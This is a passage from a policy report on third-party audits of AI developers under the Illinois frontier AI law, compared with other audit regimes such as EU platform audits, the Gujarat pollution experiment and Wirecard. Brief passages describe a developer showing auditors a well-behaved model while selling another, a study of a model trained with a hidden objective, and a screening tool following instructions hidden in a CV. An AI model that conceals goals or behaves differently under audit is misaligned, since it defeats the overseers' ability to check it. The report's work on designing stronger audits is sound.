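The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. But the Act does not require a licence, a change of auditor after some years, or a waiting period before an auditor takes a job with the developer. It also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consulting firm that has a large joint programme with a developer, as Accenture has with Anthropic, could audit that developer.

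The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The Act doesn't specify whether "materials" include the model itself. An auditor that wants to test the model would have to argue that documents alone aren't enough to check compliance.

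The auditor's signed report must describe:

- whether the developer has substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviations
- the developer's internal controls and the senior staff responsible for them
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information reviewed
- the people who carried out the audit and any conflicts of interest

The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity, but has to describe what kind of information it removed and why. The two state offices can ask to see the report, but the developer may redact that copy too. The state could therefore face the same problem as readers of METR's redacted November assessment.

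In Illinois, a developer that skips the audit, breaks its own safety framework or makes a prohibited false statement risks a civil penalty. The maximum is $1 million the first time and $3 million for every violation after that. Only the attorney general can sue, and an unfavorable audit does not block a model's release. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate-assurance audit would cost $1 million or more, so such an audit could cost more than the fine for skipping it the first time. Bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

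### What the auditor tests

The audit covers compliance with one section of the Act, and most of that section concerns the developer's "frontier AI framework", a published plan for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

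The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including when a model becomes dangerous, how the developer uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights. The Act doesn't set a minimum level of protection for any of them.

Suppose one developer promises that two people will approve every copy of its model weights. The auditor checks 200 copies, finds 12 with only one approval, and reports a deviation. Another developer promises "appropriate access controls" and lets 500 employees copy the weights freely. Its auditor may find no clear breach, although its weights are much easier to steal. Someone comparing the two reports could wrongly conclude that the second developer protects its weights better.

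Testing a product against common requirements avoids this problem. A notified body assessing face-recognition software under the AI Act checks whether the software meets Article 15, even if the provider promises less. The provider doesn't write these requirements, though they can also be vague, as Article 15 is until its standards are published.

The audit can go beyond the framework because the same section of the Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer announced that a model could not help with cyberattacks when its own tests had shown that it could, an auditor would have grounds to report a violation. However, an auditor who only reads documents may never discover the contradiction. The Act also makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

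The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check it directly. The auditor would check only whether the developer followed the incident procedures in its framework.

*Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) quotes Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill. He called the law a "huge step forward", but pointed out that a company could follow its own framework exactly and still release something risky. He wanted outsiders eventually to assess the risks directly and judge whether a model is ready for release.

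### The argument over standards

TechNet objected that Illinois would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Two other trade associations, NetChoice (2026) and the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), complained, like the associations in California, that auditors are scarce and methods are lacking. The CTA also asked Illinois to wait for results from other states.

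The Act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are a specific set of rules for auditing financial statements, and frontier AI has no equivalent. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a column in the accounting trade publication CPA Practice Advisor, raises the question of who is qualified. The first audit teams will probably need both accountants, who know how to gather evidence and stay independent, and AI evaluators, who know what to look for.

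Supporters reply that outside audits are already routine in business. The advocacy group Transparency Coalition's article *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which stake their reputations on the accounts they approve. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But the example also supports the critics, since Andersen approved the accounts despite the risk to its reputation.

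The Transparency Coalition also expects states to create the missing standards. California's September 2026 laws on assessors are part of that effort, and Virginia has ordered a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for AI auditors. But California's criteria are not due until 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois audits begin, and its register of auditors can open up to a year later.

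TechNet's objection is weaker against this kind of audit than against an audit of whether a model is safe. An auditor needs little subjective judgement to check whether two people approved each copy of the weights. Deciding whether access controls were "appropriate" requires much more, but the developer chose that word. A company worried about subjective auditors can write a more specific framework, although violations would then be easier to detect.

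### California and New York

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the final RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate closely resemble the Illinois law and use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, but unlike it, they do not require audits.

| | Illinois | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Every year from January 2028 | None | None |
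| Published safety framework | From January 2028 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three laws require large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. In California and New York, a developer could apparently comply by reporting that it used none.

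Accounts of New York's law disagree about its audit requirement. Dougherty reports that it requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm article, lists a yearly audit among the law's duties. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), also from a law firm, reports that the later amendment dropped the yearly audit, while MultiState dates its removal to an earlier stage.

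New York's RAISE Act, as amended, does not require anyone to hire an auditor. The amendment repealed the whole original article and replaced it with a new one. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, so commentary published before that date may describe the repealed text.

New York's new AI office can write rules to implement the Act and consider additional reporting requirements. The Act doesn't mention audits among them, so a rule requiring them would probably face a legal challenge.

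### Bills in Congress and California

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest AI companies to submit their language models to independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill in September 2026. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, announced the company's support for the audit requirement at a meeting with lawmakers. OpenAI had supported state bills before, but never a federal requirement for outside assessment.

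The bill has not become law. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Illinois lets developers comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own audit law, as long as the federal one requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's and meets other conditions. The White House accord probably wouldn't qualify, because it doesn't require anything.

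Another federal proposal could suspend the Illinois audits without replacing them. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft Great American AI Act that would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If Congress passed the draft unchanged in 2027, the Illinois audits might not start until 2030. Its sponsors have published the draft for discussion but have not introduced it.

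California lawmakers introduced the Assure Act, which would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies, on 7 December 2026, the first day of their new session. The bill would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026). State officials could halt a model's training in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The bill is early in the legislative process and may change a great deal, as SB 53 did.

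The bill would require Anthropic's competitors to do what Anthropic does voluntarily with METR and Accenture. A yearly auditor mostly has to reconstruct decisions from records. But auditors who spend years inside one company may come to see problems as their colleagues there do.

Lawmakers proposed other restrictions on the same day, including safety standards, emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on AI that improves itself, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

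### What New York City's hiring law produced

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen applicants unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit results and tell applicants about the tool.

The audit measures only whether the tool favours people of some sexes, races or ethnic groups over others. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. A group's "impact ratio" is its share divided by the highest group's share. If 60% of men and 40% of women score above the median, the ratio for women is 40/60, or about 0.67. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The audit also doesn't cover security, so a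 tool with perfect ratios could still follow instructions hidden in a CV.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

Some of the other 373 may not have used automated tools at all, so they didn't necessarily break the law. The law also covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and under the city's rules a tool is generally covered only if its score outweighs every other factor. A retailer using the CV-screening tool could argue that its recruiters make the decisions and use the score only to choose what to read first. Employers decide privately whether the law covers them, so an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the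 law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An employer that expects a bad audit result has a reason to decide that it is exempt.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people in the bias-auditing industry for *Auditing Work* and reached a similarly negative conclusion. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and the companies that made the tools. The interviewees also disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor, a question the law had left open.

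The city did little to find violations. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller published a review of enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The responsible city department had received only two complaints about hiring tools. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, three quarters did not reach the right department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

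Relying on complaints was unlikely to work because rejected applicants rarely know that software scored their applications. *New York AI laws, the working playbook for April 2026* (Braidwood, 2026) reports that the city was rebuilding its enforcement after the review. Braidwood runs a company that sells AI compliance services, so he has an interest in stricter enforcement.

Illinois has avoided some of these mistakes. Only a few companies will meet its revenue threshold, and the state will publish a list of large developers that have filed disclosure statements, so a missing audit report should be easy to notice. But developers often keep their computing figures secret, so a company that wrongly claimed to be below 10^26 operations would be harder to catch.

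### What audits of online platforms found

The EU has required audits of large technology companies for longer than any American state has. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers duties such as handling complaints, explaining how recommendation algorithms choose what people see, and reducing risks to elections and children.

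The Digital Services Act's rules on auditor independence are stricter than Illinois's. An audit firm can't sell the platform other services related to the audited matters for a year before or after the audit, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform may redact the published report, but must send the complete version to the European Commission and the national regulator. Breaking the Act can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

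The platforms published the first reports in late 2024. For each duty, the auditor reached a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Auditors generally found that platforms met most but not all of their duties. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that missed one duty gets the same overall opinion as a platform that missed ten.

The law that required these reports doesn't define terms such as "timely", and auditors often relied on the platform's own definitions. A platform that defines a timely reply as one within 30 days will pass more easily than one that promises an answer within two days. Audits in Illinois are likely to have the same weakness. Some auditors of the platforms also gave no conclusion on the most disputed questions, which concerned duties the Commission was already investigating.

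Researchers had predicted some of these problems. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2021), in *Taming the Few*, warned that auditors could become too dependent on the few platforms that pay them. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, expected large accounting firms to dominate the work and feared that these firms' standard methods and tight timetables would crowd out more ambitious ways of testing algorithms.

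The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, €120 million against the social network X. The investigation began before any platform had published an audit and did not depend on the audits, though they may have helped regulators in ways that regulators haven't made public.

### China's compulsory self-assessment

China requires a security assessment before some generative AI services reach the public, but technical guidance from 2024 lets providers assess their own services instead of hiring an outside assessor. The requirement comes from the country's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, and applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes most public chatbots.

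The provider submits the results in a filing to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials review the filing and can test the service themselves, which makes the procedure stricter than internal control under the AI Act. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted filings for 302 services.

The 2024 guidance contains the kind of numerical pass marks that European and American laws lack:

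- Reviewers read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- The provider puts at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model has to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should.

A provider can therefore calculate whether it has passed, but someone still has to judge each answer. The pass marks are not very demanding, since a chatbot could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass.

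"Security" also has a different meaning here. The guidance lists 31 risks, including discrimination and invasion of privacy. The first group concerns content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The numerical tests measure what the model says to users, not how easily someone could steal its weights. A national standard on the same subject as the guidance took effect in November 2025.

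## Do outside checks make products safer, and does compulsion help?

Compulsory audits of AI are too recent to show whether they prevent harm. Early results from New York City's hiring law and the EU's platform audits mostly concern whether companies complied and how auditors reached their conclusions. Other industries have a longer record. Economists tested the audit system for factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat with a randomised experiment.

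### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor makes three visits of about a day each, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the state's pollution control board. A factory that submits no report risks closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Although the audit was compulsory and external, the factory chose the auditor and paid the bill.

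Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they tested a different arrangement with the board. The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around two large cities. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed four things over two years:

- **Selection:** They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
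- **Payment:** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, which was enough to cover the work.
- **Back-checks:** Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- **Accuracy pay:** In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

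The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers back-checked some of these plants too, without warning the auditors.

Under the old system, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant across all pollutants. For airborne particles, they reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, while back-checks showed 59% above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a plant looks compliant but not suspiciously clean, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

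Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Better auditors don't explain the drop, because audit firms that worked for plants in both groups at the same time reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them.

Low audit prices help explain what had gone wrong. Plants that hired their own auditors paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors would sell a report for as little as 10,000. At those prices, auditors often can't have taken all the measurements. An honest auditor had higher costs than a dishonest one and gave its client a less favourable report, so it was likely to lose the client.

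Gujarat already had rules against this. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor whose reports proved inaccurate. But rotation does little if the plant also picks the next auditor, and the board no longer took the reports seriously enough to check them.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution in the reformed group was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the other group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate falls by almost half if one caps the most extreme 1% of readings, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those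 readings were genuine.

The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits the board's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or power of about one plant in ten. An accurate report gives a company a reason to change only if somebody is likely to act on it. That is a concern for the Illinois audits of frontier developers, which cannot block a model's release.

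The law required both groups of plants to have an audit, so the experiment doesn't measure what compulsion adds. It does show that compulsion and an outside auditor are not enough on their own. About three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year despite the threat of closure, though some said the rule did not cover them.

Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015, using software that gives neither officials nor auditors any say in who audits whom. J-PAL reports no evaluation of the larger scheme, so it is unclear whether auditors have stayed honest without researchers watching. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment, allow the government to debar auditors for falsifying or concealing facts, and leave fees to government guidelines. *The Environment Audit Rules,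 2025*, a critique on the Indian legal blog Law and Other Things, warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

Government inspections have also done well in a randomised test. California's workplace safety agency inspects some workplaces at random, and in 2012 David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that had no random inspection. The inspected workplaces later had 9.4% fewer injury claims and 26% lower claim costs. The inspectors worked for the government, so they had no client to please, and they could enforce their findings with fines.

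The Gujarat result on incentives probably applies to AI, because developers also choose and pay their auditors. The back-checks are harder to copy. In Gujarat, a back-checker could put the same instrument in the same chimney ten days later, but an AI developer may have replaced its model by then. The developer would have to preserve the audited version, with its tools and filters, for a second team to test. Assigning auditors at random would also change much less if only three firms in the world could audit a frontier developer, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms.

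### Self-declared and certified goods

The two systems seem easier to compare in electrical goods, because some need outside approval and others don't. The most direct criticism of self-declaration comes from the TIC Council, the trade association of testing, inspection and certification companies. In 2022 its members bought 120 products such as chargers, hair dryers and space heaters. All had CE marks but no sign of a third-party assessment.

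*Product Compliance in Europe* (2023), a summary by the certification company Nemko, reports that the buyers chose products at random from shops in seven EU countries and that the laboratory had no ties to the association. Of the 120 products, 85 failed and 28 were dangerous. The testing company Intertek's *15% increase in unsafe CE-marked products on the EU market since 2017* (2023) compares these results with the association's previous survey. Its headline is misleading because the 15-point increase was in products with any fault. The share of dangerous products rose six points, from 17% to 23%. With a sample of 120, the true share of dangerous products could be anywhere from about 16% to 31%, so there may have been no increase.

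The association's members would gain if the EU made their services compulsory, which is a reason for caution about how they present the results. More importantly, the 2022 study tested no certified products. It shows that many self-declared products break the rules, but not that certification would have caught the faults.

Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards bought and tested 700 consumer products in 2021 and 2022, half from shops and half online. According to its *Product safety baseline compliance research*, 360 fully complied. Of those bought online, 42 had faults that could cause harm, as did a similar number of those bought in shops.

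Australia and New Zealand have tested goods that do need outside approval. Under the EESS, their shared safety scheme for household electrical equipment, only products in the highest of three risk levels need a certificate of conformity. A regulator or a recognised outside certifier must issue it, according to Business Queensland's *In-scope electrical equipment*. Regulators bought 93 models from this level and sent them to accredited laboratories, where 57 passed, according to the Standing Committee of Officials' *Check Testing Report 2022-2023* (2026). All ten refrigerators passed, but none of the ten pool chlorinators did.

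EU law also requires a notified body to examine the design of mass-produced gas appliances. The European Commission's *Two-thirds of gas appliances fail EU checks* (2026) reports that 54 of 74 barbecues, stoves and camping cookers failed tests. Of these, 23 failed because of missing documents or markings and 31 because of performance problems such as overheating.

| Tests reported by | Who ran them | Outside approval required? | Failed | Most serious faults |
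|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemko | The testing industry | No | 85 of 120 (71%) | 28 dangerous |
| OPSS | UK government | Results not separated | 340 of 700 (49%) | 42 of 350 bought online could cause harm |
| Standing Committee of Officials | Australian and New Zealand regulators | Yes | 36 of 93 (39%) | None in the worst of five categories |
| European Commission | EU and national authorities | Yes | 54 of 74 (73%) | 5 rated high or serious risk, with some ratings pending |

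We can infer almost nothing from these failure rates about whether certification works. The Australian and New Zealand regulators chose equipment types and tests because they expected them to reveal problems. *Final Report CASP 2024*, on the EU's joint safety tests, notes that authorities typically sample by risk and that the results do not represent the whole market. The countries, products and standards also differ. A fair comparison would need certified and self-declared versions of the same product, bought at random and tested by a laboratory that didn't know which was which.

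The unsafe gas appliances also do not necessarily show that outside checks failed. A cooker that overheats may have passed a poor examination, but its maker may instead have changed the design afterwards, or no notified body may ever have examined it. The European Commission's *Market surveillance campaign finds gas cartridges and LPG cylinders are safe* (2025) reports much better results from another EU campaign, in which every cartridge and cylinder passed the critical safety tests.

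A certificate can also be false. In the Government of Canada's *Compliance Verification Project 2021-2022*, inspectors checked the certification of 50 extension cords and power bars. Eleven needed further checks, and the certifiers confirmed seven of those as valid. One product was labelled as certified for Canada but was certified only for the United States. These results are reassuring about certificates in one small market, but they don't show how safe the certified products were.

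Comparing AI systems this way would be even harder. A laboratory can buy a heater and measure its temperature against a fixed limit. But two companies that sell CV-screening tools may use the same rented model with different instructions, and both may change their products before the laboratory finishes testing them.

### PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants that several hundred thousand women received. European law required a notified body to approve its quality system and the design of the implants, and PIP hired the German company TÜV Rheinland to do this. The approved design specified medical-grade silicone gel, but for years PIP filled most of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone.

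TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance. Before the auditors arrived, staff hid the industrial silicone and the records of it. The auditors never examined the company's business records or had an implant tested. They could have exposed the fraud by comparing how much approved gel PIP had bought with how many implants it had sold. French health inspectors discovered it in March 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often.

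Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued the notified body TÜV Rheinland. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to investigate once they had evidence that a device might not comply. This left an auditor that never looked for such evidence legally safer than one that found some and ignored it. Schmitt lost her case in Germany, but French appeal courts held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

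In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits, test samples and compare the quantity of raw materials with the number of finished devices. The 2017 medical device law made the visits mandatory. Many notified bodies gave up or lost the right to certify devices after officials examined them more closely. We don't know whether patients are safer as a result, because nobody has a good count of the frauds the visits deterred.

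An AI developer could deceive an auditor in the same way, by supplying a well-behaved model for the audit and selling a different one. An unannounced check is cheaper in this case, because the auditor can open an ordinary customer account, send the same questions to the audited model and the one on sale many times, and compare the patterns of answers. This would not reveal what the company does with models it keeps for internal use, so an auditor would still need to inspect the company's own systems unannounced.

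### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both times, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The United States had certified the aircraft under a compulsory system, but Boeing employees had done much of the checking.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf while the manufacturer continues to pay them. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing gave MCAS, a flight-control system, much more power to move the tail than it had in the original design. Key FAA officials did not understand how much the system had changed, and the FAA had delegated a large part of the review to Boeing. In a 2016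 Boeing survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of the authorised employees who responded reported undue pressure.

Congress reformed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and manufacturers may not interfere with their work. Manufacturers must also disclose more about systems that can affect the flight path without the pilot's command.

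The evidence on whether this worked is mixed. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it. This was a manufacturing fault, so it is weak evidence about the new rules on design. But in February 2024 a group of experts set up under the 2020 law reported that some Boeing employees still feared retaliation for raising safety concerns. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume some of the final approvals of individual aircraft, a power the agency had taken away after the crashes.

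The two crashes show how an assessment can become outdated when an apparently small feature gains more power after the first review. They don't prove that delegation always fails. The FAA delegated work to manufacturers for decades while flying became much safer, and nobody knows how a fully independent review would have compared.

The same thing happens in AI whenever a developer gives an assessed model a new tool or permission. If the developer's own staff decide whether the change warrants reassessment, they are in the same position as Boeing's engineers. An outside auditor could receive every change automatically and choose which to examine. With changes every week, the auditor would need software to sort them, and that software could miss an important one.

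### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. German law required the audit, and EY was independent of Wirecard under the usual rules, so a compulsory third-party check failed.

The money was supposedly in accounts controlled by a trustee. An auditor normally confirms a bank balance by asking the bank. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY did not get direct confirmation of large sums from a bank in Singapore, and relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. KPMG, another accounting firm, investigated at the request of Wirecard's supervisory board and reported in April 2020 that it could not verify much of the company's business. The two firms had similar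 skills, but the board had specifically instructed KPMG to find out whether the allegations against the company were true.

In 2021 Germany required listed companies to change auditors at least every ten years and restricted the other services an auditor may sell them. It also removed the cap on what a listed company can recover from its auditor for gross negligence and gave the financial regulator stronger powers to investigate accounts. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients for two years.

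It is too early to tell whether the law has improved audits. Frauds as large as Wirecard's are so rare that several years without one would prove little. The Gujarat experiment also gives a reason to doubt that rotation helps, since auditors there produced false reports even though they had to change clients every three years.

AI auditors can already get some evidence from outside the developer. If a developer claims that it trained a model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the Illinois law, the auditor should ask the cloud company that rented out the chips for its records instead of accepting the developer's spreadsheet. But some claims have no outside source. A developer that owns its data centres may be the only party with the logs, and no third party's records can confirm that a model is unlikely to deceive people.

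### Security certificates and breaches

Many companies voluntarily buy outside assessments of their security, most often an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, such as limits on who can access customer data. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report covers how they worked over several months.

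There is no convincing evidence that either independent assessments or mandatory conformity procedures reduce breaches. Companies don't detect or disclose every breach, so the data are poor. Comparing certified companies with others could overstate the benefit of certification, because companies that already take security seriously may be more likely to seek it. The comparison could also understate the benefit, because companies with valuable data attract both more thieves and more customers who demand a certificate.

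The best-known figure in favour of outside checks comes from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme based on five basic controls, such as installing updates promptly. The government cites insurance data showing 92% fewer claims from organisations with these controls. Some of that difference probably reflects the kind of organisation that joins. At the scheme's basic level, an organisation assesses itself and an outsider reviews its answers, while the higher level includes hands-on testing. Comparing claims between the two levels would be a better way to judge outside tests than comparing members with everyone else.

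Voluntary certificates can attract untrustworthy companies. The economist Benjamin Edelman studied TRUSTe, an American company that sold privacy seals to websites, and found that sites with its seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dubious sites had more to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's standards were low enough for them to qualify. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged TRUSTe with failing to carry out more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised, and the company settled for $200,000.

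Outside checks required by private companies have not guaranteed security either. Card networks require large shops to have an outsider assess them against a payment security standard. The American retailer Target received its certificate in September 2013, and within about three months thieves had stolen some 40 million card numbers from it. One case can't show that the standard is useless, because nobody counts the thefts it prevented.

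In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American start-up that automates security compliance, of helping to produce sham SOC 2 and ISO 27001 documents. The writer alleged that different customers received nearly identical reports and that auditors' conclusions were written before anyone had reviewed the evidence. Delve denied this and said that independent auditors issued the final reports. If the accusations are accurate, the causes resemble those in Gujarat. The customer wants a certificate quickly and cheaply, and the people who later rely on it seldom read the report.

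In the same month, attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used program that connects other software to language models. The company that makes LiteLLM had obtained its security certificates through Delve. A genuine SOC 2 audit might not have prevented the attack, since it samples a company's controls and doesn't inspect every software release. Customers would therefore have been wrong to treat the certificates as evidence that the code was safe, whether or not the audit was honest.

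### Choosing, paying and checking the auditor

Competition for customers can make inspectors lenient even when the law fixes the test. In 2013, Victor Bennett and colleagues analysed nearly 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State and found that testing stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars. To prevent this in AI audits, a regulator could draw the auditor from a list and let the developer object only to a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues propose a milder remedy, which is to standardise the terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor.

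Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, and the regulator could use it to pay auditors a fee that covers the work. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their reform depended on each other. Random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for measurements. A higher fee without back-checks leaves room for secret payments from the plant, and back-checks without random assignment leave auditors with a reason to please the next client. The experiment tested all the parts together, so it did not test this argument directly. Even so, a lawmaker who copies only the cheapest part shouldn't expect the same effect.

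The case for rotating audit firms is weaker for AI than for accounting. Auditors may need months to understand a developer's systems, and a developer that must change firms would have few others to choose from. Replacing only the lead auditor would keep some of that knowledge while bringing in someone with less reason to defend earlier findings.

After the Enron scandal, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect firms that audit listed companies. Some countries refused to let its inspectors in, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those it could not. In a 2016 study, he found that auditors open to inspection reported more serious problems at their clients. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke accreditation. They also want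 AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund published studies of audit quality.

Repeating a random 20% of audits deters cheating when there are hundreds of them. With six frontier developers, that would mean repeating about one audit a year, and each auditor would have an 80% chance of not being checked. A second team could instead repeat a small, unpredictable part of every audit.

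An auditor that faces no liability has less reason to check carefully, as the victims of PIP's faulty breast implants learned. After the Target breach, two banks sued Trustwave, a security company that they said had assessed the retailer, but withdrew the case within days. Making liability unlimited would add little deterrence for a small AI audit firm, because one with $5 million in assets and insurance couldn't pay for a billion-dollar accident. It may instead lead the firm to refuse the work or write a report too cautious to be useful. Fines for specific failures, such as reporting tests it didn't run, would give it a clearer reason to be careful.

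These designs all need a way to tell good audits from bad ones. In Gujarat, the back-checks did this within days. AI regulators can't wait for a catastrophe to learn which auditors were careless, and years without one would not show that the audits were good. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it.

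Anthropic ran a related test in 2025. It trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not find it. The test used a single artificial flaw, and real ones may be harder to recognise, but a regulator could plant different flaws each year and publish how many each audit firm found.

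## How do voluntary assessment and required conformity procedures compare on the same system?

We can compare procedures, as well as auditors, by planting known faults. The AI Act's procedures for Annex III systems don't apply until 2 December 2027, so there are no real results to compare yet. But we can imagine three faults in the CV-screening tool and work out from the rules which procedure would find each one.

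Only two of the three procedures are available for the recruitment tool. The company must carry out internal control, and it can choose to buy an outside security assessment. Assessment by a notified body is not currently available, because the Commission would first have to extend that procedure to recruitment software and add a code for such software to the European Union's list of what notified bodies may assess.

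The two right-hand columns of the table follow Annexes VI and VII of the AI Act. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), explains these annexes step by step in a non-binding guide.

| | Voluntary outside security assessment | Compulsory internal control | Compulsory assessment by a notified body |
|---|---|---|---|
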